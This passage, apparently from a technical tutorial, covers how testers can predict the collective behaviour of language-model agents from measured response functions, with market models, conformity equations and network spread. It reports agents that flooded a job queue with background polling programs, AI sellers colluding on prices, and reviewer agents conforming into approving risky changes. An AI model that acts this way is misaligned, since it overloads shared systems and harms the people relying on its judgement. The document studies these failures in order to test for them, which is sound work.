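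The random traders were, however, restricted to offers that wouldn't lose them money. Without this restriction, prices fluctuated far more. Gode and Sunder regard it as a budget rule that the market imposes, but Gjerstad and Shachat (2021) argue in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* that it is a form of individual rationality. The difference matters for AI agents because a trading platform can enforce a spending limit, but it can't stop an agent from paying $90 for something worth $40 to its user, since the platform doesn't know what it is worth to the user. If agents misjudge such values, a simulation with the restriction built in will overstate the real market's efficiency.

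Cliff and Bruten (1997) replied more directly in *Zero is Not Enough*, showing that random traders' average prices can be far from the theoretical price when supply and demand are not symmetric, and that a probability calculation predicts the size of the error. They concluded that Gode and Sunder's price result was an artefact of their choice of markets. Traders with a very simple learning rule came much closer to human prices.

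In a hypothetical market with more sellers than buyers, every seller has a cost of $50 and every buyer values the good at $150. Competition between the sellers should push the price down to about $50. A random model of this market repeatedly pairs a random bid between $0 and $150 with a random asking price between $50 and $200, and splits the difference whenever the bid is at least as high as the asking price. The average price is then $100, twice the competitive price, yet the market is fully efficient if every buyer eventually trades. So the random model can predict efficiency correctly while getting the price wrong. It also can't reproduce the price collusion seen among AI sellers, because its traders never react to each other.

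Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005), in *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, tested a related model on about six million events from the London Stock Exchange. In the model, patient traders place orders at random prices and wait, impatient traders buy or sell immediately at the best available price, and waiting orders are cancelled at random. The model predicts the average spread, which is the gap between the best selling price and the best buying price:

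$$\text{spread}=\frac{\mu}{\alpha}\left(0.28+1.86\,\varepsilon^{3/4}\right),\qquad \varepsilon=\frac{\sigma\delta}{\mu}$$

Here *μ* is the rate of immediate orders, *α* is the rate of waiting orders per unit of price, *δ* is the cancellation rate, and *σ* is the typical order size. More immediate orders use up the waiting ones and widen the spread. If *ε* starts at 0.1 and *μ* doubles while *α*, *δ* and *σ* stay the same, the predicted spread grows by about 56 per cent.

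Across eleven stocks, the model explained 96 per cent of the variation in the spread and 76 per cent of the variation in how fast prices wander. Farmer and colleagues built the model before they looked at the data and could adjust only the range of prices in which they counted orders, so these results are better evidence than an explanation fitted afterwards. The model also has errors, such as prices that reverse direction too often, which would give real traders easy profits.

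The model's success also depends on measured inputs. Farmer and colleagues took the order rates from the same period as the spreads, so the model predicts the spread for a given flow of orders but not the flow itself. They describe the flow as harder to explain, since it depends on how traders think and behave.

### The polling rate that overloads a job queue

An experiment by Anthropic shows the same division between rules and behaviour. In it, agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up background programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

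Anthropic gives neither the number of agents nor the capacity of the system, so suppose there were 40 agents and the system could process 100 requests a second. The queue overloads when requests arrive faster than the system can process them. If each agent polls *r* times a second, that happens when

$$40r>100,\qquad\text{so } r>2.5.$$

Delays start to grow before that point. If requests arrive at random moments and processing times also vary at random, the average time from arrival to completion is 1/(100 − 40*r*) seconds.

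| Polls per agent per second | Total requests per second | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 | 0.05 seconds on average |
| 2.4 | 96 | 0.25 seconds on average |
| 2.49 | 99.6 | 2.5 seconds on average |
| 30 | 1,200 | Backlog grows by 1,100 requests a second |

If each agent polls 30 times a second, the backlog reaches 66,000 requests after one minute, and a request joining the queue then waits eleven minutes. Four agents polling at that rate are enough to overload the system, even if the other thirty-six do nothing.

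A system can be overloaded even when the average request rate is manageable if agents act at the same moment, which is quite likely when they run on the same model with similar prompts. Suppose all 40 agents poll once a second, on the second. The system is busy only 40 per cent of the time, but if the queue has room for 30 requests, it turns away about ten every second. A simulation with random arrival times would nearly always miss this.

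The company could limit each agent to two requests a second. Forty agents could then never send more than 80 requests a second on average, whatever their goals, and a search over all permitted actions would confirm this. The guarantee fails if agents can start helpers that have their own allowance, because 51 agents could send 102 requests a second, which is too many.

Without such a limit, the rules determine the threshold of 2.5 polls a second but not how often agents will poll. A tester might script the agents to poll at most once a second, reasoning that a language model needs several seconds for each step. The simulated load would then never exceed 40 requests a second, and the queue would look safe. The agents in Anthropic's experiment polled much faster because they used programs to poll for them, which the script would not have included.

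## Predicting a group from measurements of one agent

If every agent in a group runs the same model with the same prompt and sees the same totals, a tester can calculate from one agent's response function where the group will tend to settle.

The method suits language models better than people. Baumann and Starnini point out that an agent given the same prompt behaves the same way in a measurement as in a group, whereas people may behave differently in a laboratory.

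### Measuring the response function

For the fifty voters, the tester collects 200 answers to each of the fifty possible boards. De Marzo and colleagues gave every agent on the list a new random name and shuffled the list before each query, so that a preference for a particular name or for the first line would not be mistaken for conformity.

The balance of opinion on the board is

$$m=\frac{\text{rejections}-\text{approvals}}{\text{all votes}},$$

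which is +1 if everyone rejects the change, −1 if everyone approves it and 0 if the votes are evenly split. Let *P*(*m*) be the probability that the agent rejects the change when it sees balance *m*. De Marzo and colleagues found that one formula fitted this probability well for almost all the models and questions they tried:

$$P(m)=\tfrac12\left[\tanh\big(\beta(m+h)\big)+1\right]$$

Here tanh is an S-shaped function that rises from −1 to +1. The bias, *h*, sets the point at which the agent is undecided, which is *m* = −*h*. With *h* = 0.2, the agent is undecided when it sees thirty approvals and twenty rejections. The strength of conformity, *β*, sets how steeply the curve rises around that point. At *β* = 2, if five colleagues switch sides there, the agent's chance of rejecting changes by about 19 percentage points. At *β* = 0, the agent ignores the board and has a 50% chance of rejecting.

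A tester can find both numbers with ordinary logistic regression, because the formula makes the log-odds of rejection linear in *m*, with slope 2*β*. The logs of a running group can replace separate queries if they contain enough variety. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, fitted the same kind of curve to update logs from three small models whose agents each saw four neighbours and answered yes or no. Bias outweighed the neighbours' influence in all three, so a group of these agents would agree mainly because each member would have given the same answer anyway. In Llama 3.1 8B at the lowest temperature, four neighbours in agreement had about half as much influence as the model's own preference for one of the two words.

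Some of this bias comes from the labels. De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) found in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* that agents strongly preferred "yes" when offered a choice between "yes" and "no" with no question attached. Researchers who want to study conformity alone use meaningless letters and swap them at random. But the voting company should measure with the words "approve" and "reject", because any preference for "approve" will also affect the real system.

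### Why a group can get stuck

The next step uses a mean-field approximation, in which each agent reacts to the average behaviour of the others and luck cancels out. Count a new rejection as +1 and a new approval as −1. The average new vote is then 2*P*(*m*) − 1, which equals tanh(*β*(*m* + *h*)). If this average is higher than the current balance, rejections accumulate. If it is lower, approvals do. The group stops drifting when the two are equal:

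$$m=\tanh\big(\beta(m+h)\big)$$

On a graph, the solutions are the points where the S-shaped curve crosses the diagonal. With weak conformity there is one crossing, on the side the agents prefer. With strong conformity and a small bias there are three. The outer two are stable, and the middle one is a tipping point, where a small change moves the whole group to another outcome.

Suppose that the agents lean towards rejection, so *h* is positive. As *h* grows, the curve shifts until the unwanted stable state and the tipping point merge and vanish. At that moment the curve touches the diagonal without crossing it, so its slope must be 1. The slope at a steady state is *β*(1 − *m*²), and setting it to 1 gives

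$$m=-\sqrt{1-\frac1\beta}.$$

Substituting this into the equation for the steady state and solving for *h* gives the limit

$$h_c=\sqrt{1-\frac1\beta}-\frac1\beta\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\frac1\beta},$$

where artanh is the inverse of tanh. A group whose bias is smaller than *h<sub>c</sub>* can stay in the state its members do not prefer. If *β* is 1 or less, no group can. The limit is 0.14 at *β* = 1.5, 0.27 at *β* = 2 and 0.43 at *β* = 3, so the more strongly agents conform, the more bias they need to be safe.

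### Fifty voters with slightly different biases

If the company measures *β* = 2, the limit is 0.266. When facing an even split, an agent with a bias of 0.2 rejects the risky change 69 per cent of the time, compared with 77 per cent for an agent with a bias of 0.3.

| Approvals on the board | Chance that the next vote is an approval, *h* = 0.2 | Chance that the next vote is an approval, *h* = 0.3 |
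|---|---|---|
| 50 (100%) | 96% | 94% |
| 45 (90%) | 92% | 88% |
| 40 (80%) | 83% | 77% |
| 35 (70%) | 69% | 60% |
| 30 (60%) | 50% | 40% |
| 25 (50%) | 31% | 23% |
| 0 (0%) | 1% | 1% |

Approvals become more common whenever the chance in the table is higher than the share already on the board. With *h* = 0.2, this happens at forty and forty-five approvals. A group that starts near full approval therefore settles at about 94 per cent, or forty-seven approvals, and the system accepts a change that every agent leans against. The tipping point is about thirty-six approvals, and a group that starts with fewer moves to almost unanimous rejection.

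With *h* = 0.3, the chance of an approval is below the current share of approvals on every board where that share is at least half. The stuck state is gone, and the group ends up rejecting the change wherever it starts.

A gap of eight percentage points in one agent's behaviour thus separates a group that can accept nearly every risky change from one that eventually rejects them all. With 200 queries, the standard error of a measured 69 per cent is

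$$\sqrt{\frac{0.69\times0.31}{200}}\approx0.033,$$

or about 3 points. The limit *h<sub>c</sub>* corresponds to 74 per cent rejection at an even split. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 63 to 75 per cent for the first agent and from 71 to 83 per cent for the second, so both contain the limit. A tester who relied on the even split alone would overlook the stuck state about one time in twenty when it exists, and wrongly predict it about one time in five when it doesn't.

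More queries easily solve this problem. If *β* is known, about 1,200 queries at the even split would put the second agent two standard errors away from the limit. Fitting all fifty boards together also helps if the formula fits, because it uses all 10,000 answers.

### How luck frees a small group

The mean-field calculation leaves out chance, which matters in a group of fifty. With *h* = 0.2, the number of approvals in the stuck group fluctuates around forty-seven as individual agents happen to vote against the majority. If enough of them do so in a short time, the number on the board drops below thirty-six, and conformity then pulls the group towards rejection.

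The average waiting time can be calculated from the response function by adding up the expected number of votes needed to get from each count of rejections to the next. Starting from full approval, with one round meaning one vote per agent on average, the group reaches an even split after the following times:

| Group size | Average number of rounds to reach an even split, *β* = 2, *h* = 0.2 |
|---|---|
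| 20 | 43 |
| 50 | about 150 |
| 100 | about 1,000 |
| 200 | about 50,000 |

The time grows exponentially with group size because a larger group needs more simultaneous coincidences to escape its current state. The same formula describes a simple magnet in which each atom aligns with the average of the others, and physicists have studied such escapes in detail. *Glauber dynamics on the Erdős–Rényi random graph*, a 2019 paper on such magnets, describes the two states as valleys separated by an energy barrier and gives the average time to cross it.

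For the company, the number of rounds before voting closes matters as much as the steady states. If voting lasts ten rounds, a group of fifty with *h* = 0.2 has less than a 7 per cent chance of escaping the stuck state in time. The group with *h* = 0.3 has no stuck state, but it still takes about eleven rounds on average to get from full approval to an even split, because it drifts slowly past the place where the stuck state would be at a lower *h*. A vote that closes after ten rounds could easily accept the change. A tester would miss this risk by solving only for the steady states, but could find it by simulating the votes one by one.

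### Tests with nine language models

De Marzo and colleagues measured response functions for nine language models, including small open models, GPT-5 mini and a Gemini 2.5 Flash model. They used groups of fifty and 100 pairs of opinions, from abortion law to pizza versus pasta. A group can get stuck on pairs that fall below the limit. These made up more than 60 per cent of the pairs for Gemma 3 27B, about 60 per cent for Gemini and 30 per cent for GPT-5 mini.

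To test the limit, the researchers chose 20 pairs for each model and ran real groups ten times per pair, for 1,800 runs in total. Each group started with about 95 per cent of its agents on the side the model did not prefer. As predicted, groups below the calculated line mostly stayed where they had started, and groups above it returned to the side the model preferred.

A second test concerned tipping points. De Marzo and colleagues added stubborn agents that never changed their opinion. Let *z* be the number of stubborn agents divided by the number of ordinary ones, and let *s* be +1 if they always reject and −1 if they always approve. The balance *m<sub>t</sub>* on the whole board then satisfies

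$$m_t=\tanh\big(\beta(m_t+h)\big)+z\,(s-m_t),$$

and the same argument about slopes gives the value of *z* at which one of the stable states vanishes. The predicted values clustered around the observed ones across all nine models, with some scatter. In one run with Gemma, 35 stubborn agents pushed fifty others to the side they had not preferred on a question about gender, and the fifty stayed there after the 35 had left. On an energy question outside the risky region, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect.

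For the fifty voters with *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.2, the equation predicts that about twenty agents that always approve would switch a group from rejecting the change to approving it. It also suggests that adding only three agents that always reject would remove the stuck state, although the group would still need time to leave it.

These tests are impressive but less demanding than they look. Each agent has no memory and sees only a list of opinions, so the group's behaviour has to follow from the response function. The experiments confirm that two fitted numbers describe that function well enough and that fifty agents are enough for a calculation based on averages.

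### Why testing an agent alone misses the failure

In the voting example, an agent that sees no board approves the risky change one time in ten. A tester might take this as the agent's bias and put it into the formula. At *β* = 2, a 90 per cent chance of rejection at *m* = 0 would mean *h* = 0.55. This is twice the limit, so the tester would conclude that the group cannot get stuck.

The mistake is to treat an empty board as an even split. An evenly split board shows that twenty-five colleagues have approved the change, and the agent may take that as evidence that the change is harmless. If it then rejects the change only 69 per cent of the time, *h* is 0.2 and the group can get stuck. Repeating the test without a board won't reveal this, but testing a single agent can if the tester shows it the board it would see inside the group.

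When the board shows forty-five approvals, the agent with *h* = 0.2 approves the change 92 per cent of the time, compared with only 10 per cent when it sees no votes.

### Biases that no agent has at the start

Sometimes the relevant situation is a history of earlier encounters. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) had agents play a naming game. In each step, two agents from a group of 24 each chose a name, usually a single letter. Both gained 100 points if the names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent remembered its last five encounters, and the prompt did not mention a group.

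Each group settled on one name, but some names won much more often than others, even when a single agent with an empty memory had no detectable preference. Llama 3.1 70B's choices between the letters Q and M show why. In its first encounter, the agent picked M in 50.8 per cent of 10,000 trials, which is indistinguishable from a coin flip. It picked M 48.7 per cent of the time in the second encounter and 56.3 per cent in the third.

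The difference came from how agents reacted to failure. An agent that had failed to match its partner with M and then with Q went back to M 85 per cent of the time. An agent that had failed with Q and then with M went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. M therefore became slightly more common, so agents that tried it succeeded more often and, as a result, kept using it.

The bias also affected what share of stubborn agents it took to overturn an established name. This ranged from 2 per cent (one agent in a group of 48) in one case with Llama 3 70B to 67 per cent in one case with Llama 2 70B.

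Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the models may have learned the game from their training data. They showed the rules to 14 models, and most of them identified a coordination game and said that repeating a successful choice was the best move. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, answered that the models they asked all responded as though they were facing a single partner. If every agent had stuck to its first successful name, different pairs would have kept different names and the group would never have agreed. Knowledge of the game also wouldn't explain why one letter beats another.

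The reply is convincing about the bias. The origin of the behaviour also matters less for predicting failures than for social science, because a group whose bias comes from its training data is still biased. But the objection weakens the case for applying the results to other tasks, because agents that recognise a textbook game may behave differently in a task unlike anything they have read about.

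### How group size changes the outcome

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) turned this game into an interaction-level simulation in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. With two words and a memory of five encounters, an agent can be in 1,365 memory states. For each state, they read the probability of each word directly from the scores the language model assigns to possible next words. They could then simulate groups of thousands of agents without running the language model again.

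They checked the shortcut by comparing the recorded probabilities with 1,000 sampled answers for each of 64 memory states. Four states differed at the 5 per cent level, about as many as chance would produce. They also ran groups of real agents for three combinations of model and word pair, and the results closely matched the simulation at each group size tested.

Across four models and eleven word pairs, interaction sometimes strengthened a single agent's preference, sometimes reversed it and sometimes created a preference where there had been none. For the pair "her" and "his", individual agents had nearly the same tendencies in all four models, but groups built on Qwen and Phi-4 tended towards "her" and groups built on GPT-4o and Llama tended towards "his". A tester who looked only at first choices would have had no reason to expect this difference.

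Group size also changed the results. In small groups, the word that happened to succeed in the first few encounters often won. In larger groups, these chance effects averaged out, and the systematic tendency towards one word decided the outcome. When GPT-4o groups chose between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended with "African" rose from 63 per cent at the smallest of four group sizes shown to 100 per cent at the largest. A single Llama agent was more likely to choose "straight" than "gay", and this tendency reversed only in groups of six or more, so a test with two agents would have predicted the wrong word for those larger groups.

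Above a certain group size, every run that reached agreement ended with the same word, as the mean-field equations predicted. That size ranged from two agents for one combination to about 10,000 for another, so fifty agents, or even a thousand, may be too few for a mean-field prediction. A tester can check whether a group is large enough by simulating groups of several sizes with the measured response function and comparing the results with the equations, which takes almost no compute.

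For two word pairs, large Llama groups never settled on either word. The equations also predicted this exception, showing that complete agreement was not a stable state in these cases.

Making a group larger reduces the role of chance, but whether that helps depends on where the group starts. In the naming game, everyone starts with an empty memory and a large group reliably settles on the favoured word, whereas the fifty voters start with a board full of approvals, which reliably keeps a large group stuck.

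Group size can also change the response function. In the 2024 experiments by De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, conformity weakened in most models as the list of opinions grew longer, and GPT-4o could no longer reach full agreement at about 80 agents. In the 2026 experiments, conformity stayed the same or rose slightly between 20 and 500 agents, while bias tended to shrink, which would make larger groups easier to trap. The two studies used different models and prompts, so it isn't safe to assume either trend. A company that plans to expand from 50 reviewers to 500 should measure again with boards of 500.

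### Options, wording and difficulty

The formula covers two options. When fifty voters can only approve or reject, an agent can see fifty possible boards. With a third option, such as "ask for changes", there are 1,275, and with a fourth there are 22,100. Measuring all 22,100 at 200 queries each would take more than four million queries, so the tester has to guess a formula and check it on a sample of boards.

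The number of memory states also grows quickly. Each additional encounter that an agent in the naming game can remember multiplies it by about four, so an agent that can remember ten encounters has 1.4 million possible memory states. If agents see only some of the others, a single balance *m* no longer describes what every agent reacts to.

Prompt wording matters even when the agent has only two options. De Marzo and colleagues (2026) tried five versions of their prompt on three models. The S-shape appeared in every case, but *β* and *h* shifted enough that some questions could fall on the safe side of the limit with one prompt and on the unsafe side with another. Other details of the display can matter too. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* (2026), four of six models tended to conform more when votes were public. By contrast, *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026)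 reports that the authority behind a norm made no significant difference. Agents conformed 80 to 88 per cent of the time whether the norm came from casual remarks by a few people or from an executive order. Testers can't easily guess in advance which details are harmless, so they should copy the real board and instructions exactly.

*A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested newer frontier models and found conformity in all of them. The effect was strong when the group's answer was close to the one the model would have given alone, and negligible when the two were far apart. Ten colleagues often had no more influence than five, which fits the formula because five and ten unanimous colleagues produce the same balance.

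Task difficulty is probably a bigger problem for the voting company. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) reports that each model conformed most on the tasks it found hardest. A single response function for all "risky" changes would therefore mix obvious dangers, which agents reject whatever the board shows, with subtle ones, where they follow their colleagues.

Suppose that *β* is 2 for all risky changes, but that half of them are subtle, with *h* = 0.1, and half are obvious, with *h* = 0.6. A tester who pools the answers finds that agents facing an even split reject 76 per cent of the changes. The steady states calculated from the pooled curve include no stuck state, so the group looks safe. But it can get stuck on every subtle change, because all fifty agents vote on the same change and so follow the curve for subtle changes, not the pooled curve. The tester should measure separate curves for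 different kinds of change, and preferably for several individual changes of each kind.

Group behaviour is harder to predict when agents exchange free-form messages. In De Marzo and colleagues' experiments, the models did little or no reasoning, and agents saw only one of two labels for each colleague. A real reviewer might read a comment such as "I ran the tests and the security check is redundant". Following that comment is good judgement if it is correct, but if it is wrong, that one comment may persuade more agents than forty bare approvals would. A count of votes cannot represent either case. Researchers have fitted simple rules to agents that exchange written arguments, but the agents' responses vary. In the experiments in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations* (Cau, Failla and Rossetti, 2026), agents could accept an argument, ignore it or move further away from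 it, and two language models showed different patterns in the same network.

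## Networks, memory and uneven information

The fifty voters are easy to simplify because they all read the same board. If each voter instead saw only the votes of its own team, or those of the colleagues it works with, the average vote might no longer be enough to predict what the group does next. A tester can often find out whether it is before running a large simulation.

### The condition for a valid simplification

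Suppose the company splits the reviewers into two teams of twenty-five, and each agent sees only its own team's votes. The agents respond as before, with *β* = 2 and *h* = 0.2. Twenty-five of the fifty votes are currently approvals.

If both teams are evenly split, each agent has a 31 per cent chance of approving. If one team unanimously approves and the other unanimously rejects, agents in the first team have a 96 per cent chance of approving and those in the second have a 1 per cent chance, an average of about 48 per cent. The total number of approvals is the same in both cases, so a rule that uses only that total cannot produce both results.

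A simplification is valid if two procedures give the same result. One procedure advances the full system by one step and then simplifies. The other simplifies first and then advances the simple model by one step. If *P* is the simplification, Φ is one step of the full system and Φ̂ is one step of the simple model, the condition is

$$P\,\Phi=\hat\Phi\,P$$

with the operation on the right done first. For the voters, *P* replaces fifty votes by the share of approvals. With one board for everyone, the two sides agree except for chance. With two teams they disagree, but they agree again if *P* keeps two shares, one for each team.

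A tester can check the condition with short runs because it concerns a single step. The tester builds two groups that look identical after simplification, runs each for one round several times, and compares the averages. A clear difference means that the simplification has removed information needed for the prediction. Agreement is weaker evidence because another pair of groups might still differ, so the tester should choose pairs that are as different as the simplification permits. For example, the dissenting votes could all be in one team in the first group and spread over both teams in the second.

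### Unpredictable in detail, predictable in outline

A system can be practically impossible to predict in detail and still follow a simple rule in outline, so the complexity of language models does not by itself rule out a simplification that meets this condition. Israeli and Goldenfeld's *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* demonstrated this with cellular automata. Each automaton is a row of black or white cells, and a cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules. One of them, rule 110, can carry out any computation that a computer can, so there is no general shortcut for finding its state after a million steps.

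Israeli and Goldenfeld replaced each block of neighbouring cells with a single cell and searched for a new rule that satisfied the condition exactly, whatever the starting pattern. They found one for 240 of the 256 rules. Rule 146, for instance, produces patterns that look random. If each block of three cells becomes one cell, which is black only when all three were black, the result follows a rule in which black regions shrink steadily from the edges. A small change to the original cells can spread ever further through the detailed pattern without changing the coarser one.

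Israeli and Goldenfeld give a more practical example in their longer paper, *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems*. They simplified a rule that resembles one-lane traffic, where a car moves forward if the space ahead is free. The simplified version has three states, which roughly correspond to empty road, flowing traffic and a jam. It shows where the jams are without tracking individual cars.

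A simplified description can be predictable without being useful, so *Interdisciplinarity in Socio-economics, mathematical analysis and predictability of complex systems* (2008) is too optimistic when it concludes from this work that a predictive theory may simply depend on finding the right level of description. One simplification of rule 110 marks a block of five cells as black if it contains the pattern 01010 and white otherwise. Rule 110 never produces this pattern, so the simplified version is entirely white from the first step onwards. This prediction is always right, but it is useless unless 01010 is the failure one is worried about.

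Cellular automata are also more regular than groups of agents, because every cell follows the same rule and nothing is random. The results prove that a simple description can exist, but not that one is likely to exist for any particular group of agents. Even for cellular automata, Israeli and Goldenfeld could not simplify sixteen rules, and they don't know whether more computing power would have helped.

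### Shared, community and local signals

For groups of language models, Itkin argues that what the agents perceive largely decides whether one average agent can replace them. He classifies a simulation by whose behaviour each agent reacts to and by how much of the past affects its decisions. The first question gives three cases:

| What an agent reacts to | Example | Error of the average agent as the group grows | What the model should keep |
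|---|---|---|---|
| A signal everyone shares | One voting board | Falls as 1/√*N* | One average |
| A signal shared within a community | A separate board for each team | Stops falling | One average per community |
| Its own contacts | Posts by accounts it follows | Depends on the network and may even grow | Number of contacts, and how connected agents resemble each other |

With a shared signal, identical agents all have the same probability *p* of approving, and only chance separates the actual share of approvals from *p*. The typical gap after one round is

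$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}.$$

At *p* = 0.5, it is about 7 percentage points for 50 agents and 0.7 points for 5,000.

If each team has its own board and one board shows a wrong count, everyone on that team reacts to the same mistake. Adding members to a team does not reduce the error, but adding teams does if their mistakes are independent. In Itkin's theory, having sixteen times as many teams cuts the error to a quarter, as long as the agents' response is nearly linear.

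Local signals are the hardest case for abstract simulations. Itkin built a simple model of Smallville, a simulated town where 25 language-model agents spread a party invitation by word of mouth and 13 heard about it. In Itkin's model, an average of 11.4 agents heard about the party when each had about six acquaintances, but all 25 did when every informed agent could talk to everyone. A tester who ignored the network would have overestimated the spread by a factor of about two. The 11.4 figure is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because Itkin did not have the town's real network of acquaintances, and the result changes with the number assumed. About 7 agents heard with four acquaintances each, and about 19 with ten.

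Itkin also modelled AgentSociety, a simulated city. The error of an average agent grew with the population when each agent's number of contacts also grew, but levelled off when that number stayed fixed. So a model that works for a hundred agents may do worse for ten thousand, even though chance matters less in the larger group.

The same software can belong to two classes, depending on its configuration. OASIS, a social media simulator, can show everyone one ranking of popular posts or give each community a feed that matches its interests. In Itkin's reconstruction, using an average agent to represent the population worked well with the common ranking but left a lasting error with the community feeds. A tester therefore has to examine the configuration the company will use.

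### Why individual mistakes do not always cancel

One might expect mistakes to average out if each agent misreads the board independently. That depends on the shape of the response function.

Suppose the board shows forty approvals, but half the agents load an outdated copy with thirty and the other half a copy with fifty. The agents see forty approvals on average, and the response function gives an 83 per cent chance of approving at that count. But agents who see thirty approve 50 per cent of the time and those who see fifty approve 96 per cent of the time, an average of 73 per cent. The prediction from the average count is therefore ten points too high, and adding more agents will not correct it. The gap arises because the response curve levels off at high approval, so seeing ten extra approvals raises an agent's chance of approving by less than seeing ten fewer lowers it.

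Let *d* be this permanent gap and *v* the variance of the agents' responses caused by their different perceptions. The part of the error that comes from chance shrinks as √(*v*/*N*), so a larger group stops helping at roughly

$$N^*=\frac{v}{d^2}\approx\frac{4A'^2}{A''^2\sigma^2}$$

agents, where *A*′ is the slope of the response, *A*″ its curvature and *σ*² the variance of what the agents perceive.

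Itkin calculated this number for the two decisions of his simulated households, with responses fitted to a DeepSeek model. The response for consumption is nearly a straight line, and the error should keep falling up to about 25,000 agents. The response for work levels off sharply, and the error should stop falling at about 29 agents. As expected, the error for work was the same with 3,200 agents as with 100. These limits are rough. When Itkin estimated the limit for work from the simulated errors instead of the formula, he got about 140.

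Curvature causes no error when every agent sees exactly the same signal, because all agents then sit at the same point on the curve. Itkin proves this for a simple class of societies, in which each agent's next state is a fixed multiple of its current one, plus a response to the population average, plus independent noise. He also proves the formulas for community errors and for *N*\*, but they are exact only for straight-line responses, which have no permanent gap, and are approximations for curved ones. His most general claim is that the total error is bounded by the sum of a term for perception, one for memory and one for curvature. He calls this a heuristic because he has not derived the terms or shown how large the bound is. The classification is a good guide to what to measure first, but it does not prove that a simplification will work.

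### A thousand agents that share posts

Baumann and Starnini tested local signals in much more detail. Their 1,000 agents ran on mistral:7b, a small open model, and each saw only what its contacts had done. They used three kinds of network: a sparse random network averaging two contacts per agent, a denser one averaging five, and one averaging about six in which a few hubs had very many.

A run starts with some randomly chosen agents sharing a post. Whenever more of the peers an agent follows share it, the agent receives a prompt with the post and a statement that *m* of the *k* peers it follows support it. The agent is instructed to act as a user who wants to maximise engagement, and answers yes or no to sharing the post. If it declines, it is asked again when another peer it follows shares. Sharing is permanent, and the run ends when a round produces no new sharers.

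To predict these runs, Baumann and Starnini measured *f*(*m*, *k*), the probability that an agent shares when *m* of its *k* contacts have shared, with 200 queries for each combination. The probability depended on both the number and the fraction of sharing contacts. An agent with 2 sharing contacts out of 10 shared at most 1 per cent of the time. With 20 out of 100, the same fraction, it shared between 20 and 94 per cent of the time, depending on the post.

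#### From one decision to a whole network

An agent with *m* sharing contacts has had *m* chances to share. If several contacts share in the same round, the simulation still asks the agent about each number in turn. The agent has no memory, so its decisions are independent, and the probability that it declined every time is the product of the separate probabilities of declining. The probability that it has shared by then is therefore

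$$F(m,k)=1-\prod_{m'=1}^{m}\big(1-f(m',k)\big).$$

If an agent shares with probability 0.1 at the first exposure, 0.3 at the second and 0.6 at the third, it declines all three with probability 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.252. So *F*, the probability that it shares at least once, is 0.748, which is higher than the 0.6 for the last exposure alone.

The next step is a mean-field calculation that keeps the number of contacts. Let *q* be the probability that the agent at the end of a randomly chosen link shares the post, *ρ*₀ the share of agents that start as sharers, and *w<sub>k</sub>* the probability that the link leads to an agent with *k* contacts. Then

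$$q=\rho_0+(1-\rho_0)\sum_k w_k\sum_{m=0}^{k-1}\binom{k-1}{m}q^m(1-q)^{k-1-m}F(m,k).$$

In words, the agent either started as a sharer or was persuaded by some of its other *k* − 1 contacts. The tester starts with *q* = 0 and recalculates *q* until it stops changing. The formula treats an agent's contacts as independent, which is reasonable if few of them are connected to each other.

With the measured responses, this calculation gives the share of agents that must start as sharers for the post to reach at least half the network:

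| Post | Sparse random network | Denser random network | Network with hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be limited." | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| "Migration must be stopped." | more than 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

#### False alarms and a miss from the average response

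Baumann and Starnini then repeated the prediction with a response that depended only on the fraction of contacts who had shared the post, which they calculated by averaging the measured curves over all the numbers of contacts that occur in a network. This averaged response overestimated the spread of the first three posts on every network, and of the gun post on the two denser networks.

The error was largest on the network with hubs. Agents with many contacts share a post when a smaller fraction of those contacts has shared it. Only 11 per cent of agents have ten or more contacts, but they account for 94 per cent of the weight in the average, which counts each number of contacts equally, however few agents have it. This makes the average agent far too easy to persuade. The calculation predicts that a post needs at most 1 per cent of agents as initial sharers to reach half the network, but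 the actual figure in the table is between 4 and 13 per cent. If the starting percentage falls between the predicted and actual figures, the calculation wrongly predicts that the post will reach half the network.

On the sparse network, the same method failed to predict the spread of the gun post. Most agents there have few contacts, so a post can spread from a small start only if one sharing contact is often enough to persuade an agent to share. For an agent with three contacts, one of which had shared, the measured probability *f*(1, 3) was 0.82 for the gun post and at most 0.23 for the other three posts. The averaged response gives 0.45 for the gun post, so it underestimated the final spread by up to half the population.

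The plain average is crude. Counting each agent equally is fairer and reduces the average error in the predicted spread from 14 to 9 percentage points. Giving more weight to the agents a post is likely to reach lowers the average error to 7.6 points. With either method, the error is still at least about 3 points for every combination of post and network.

The response of an agent in one large group, where everyone sees everyone, is usually an even worse substitute. Baumann and Starnini gave all agents the response of an agent with 155 contacts. This predicted that every post would take over every network from a start of 0.5 per cent if the response depended on the fraction of contacts spreading the post, but almost no spread if it depended on their number. A company that has measured how its reviewers respond when shown forty-nine votes therefore can't reuse the result if each reviewer will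 see only five.

A tester also cannot correct the result by multiplying it by a single factor for the network, because the errors differed by a factor of about two even on one network and for posts whose responses depended about equally on the number of contacts. The error also depends on which combinations of *m* and *k* occur as the post spreads.

#### Why the full measurement worked

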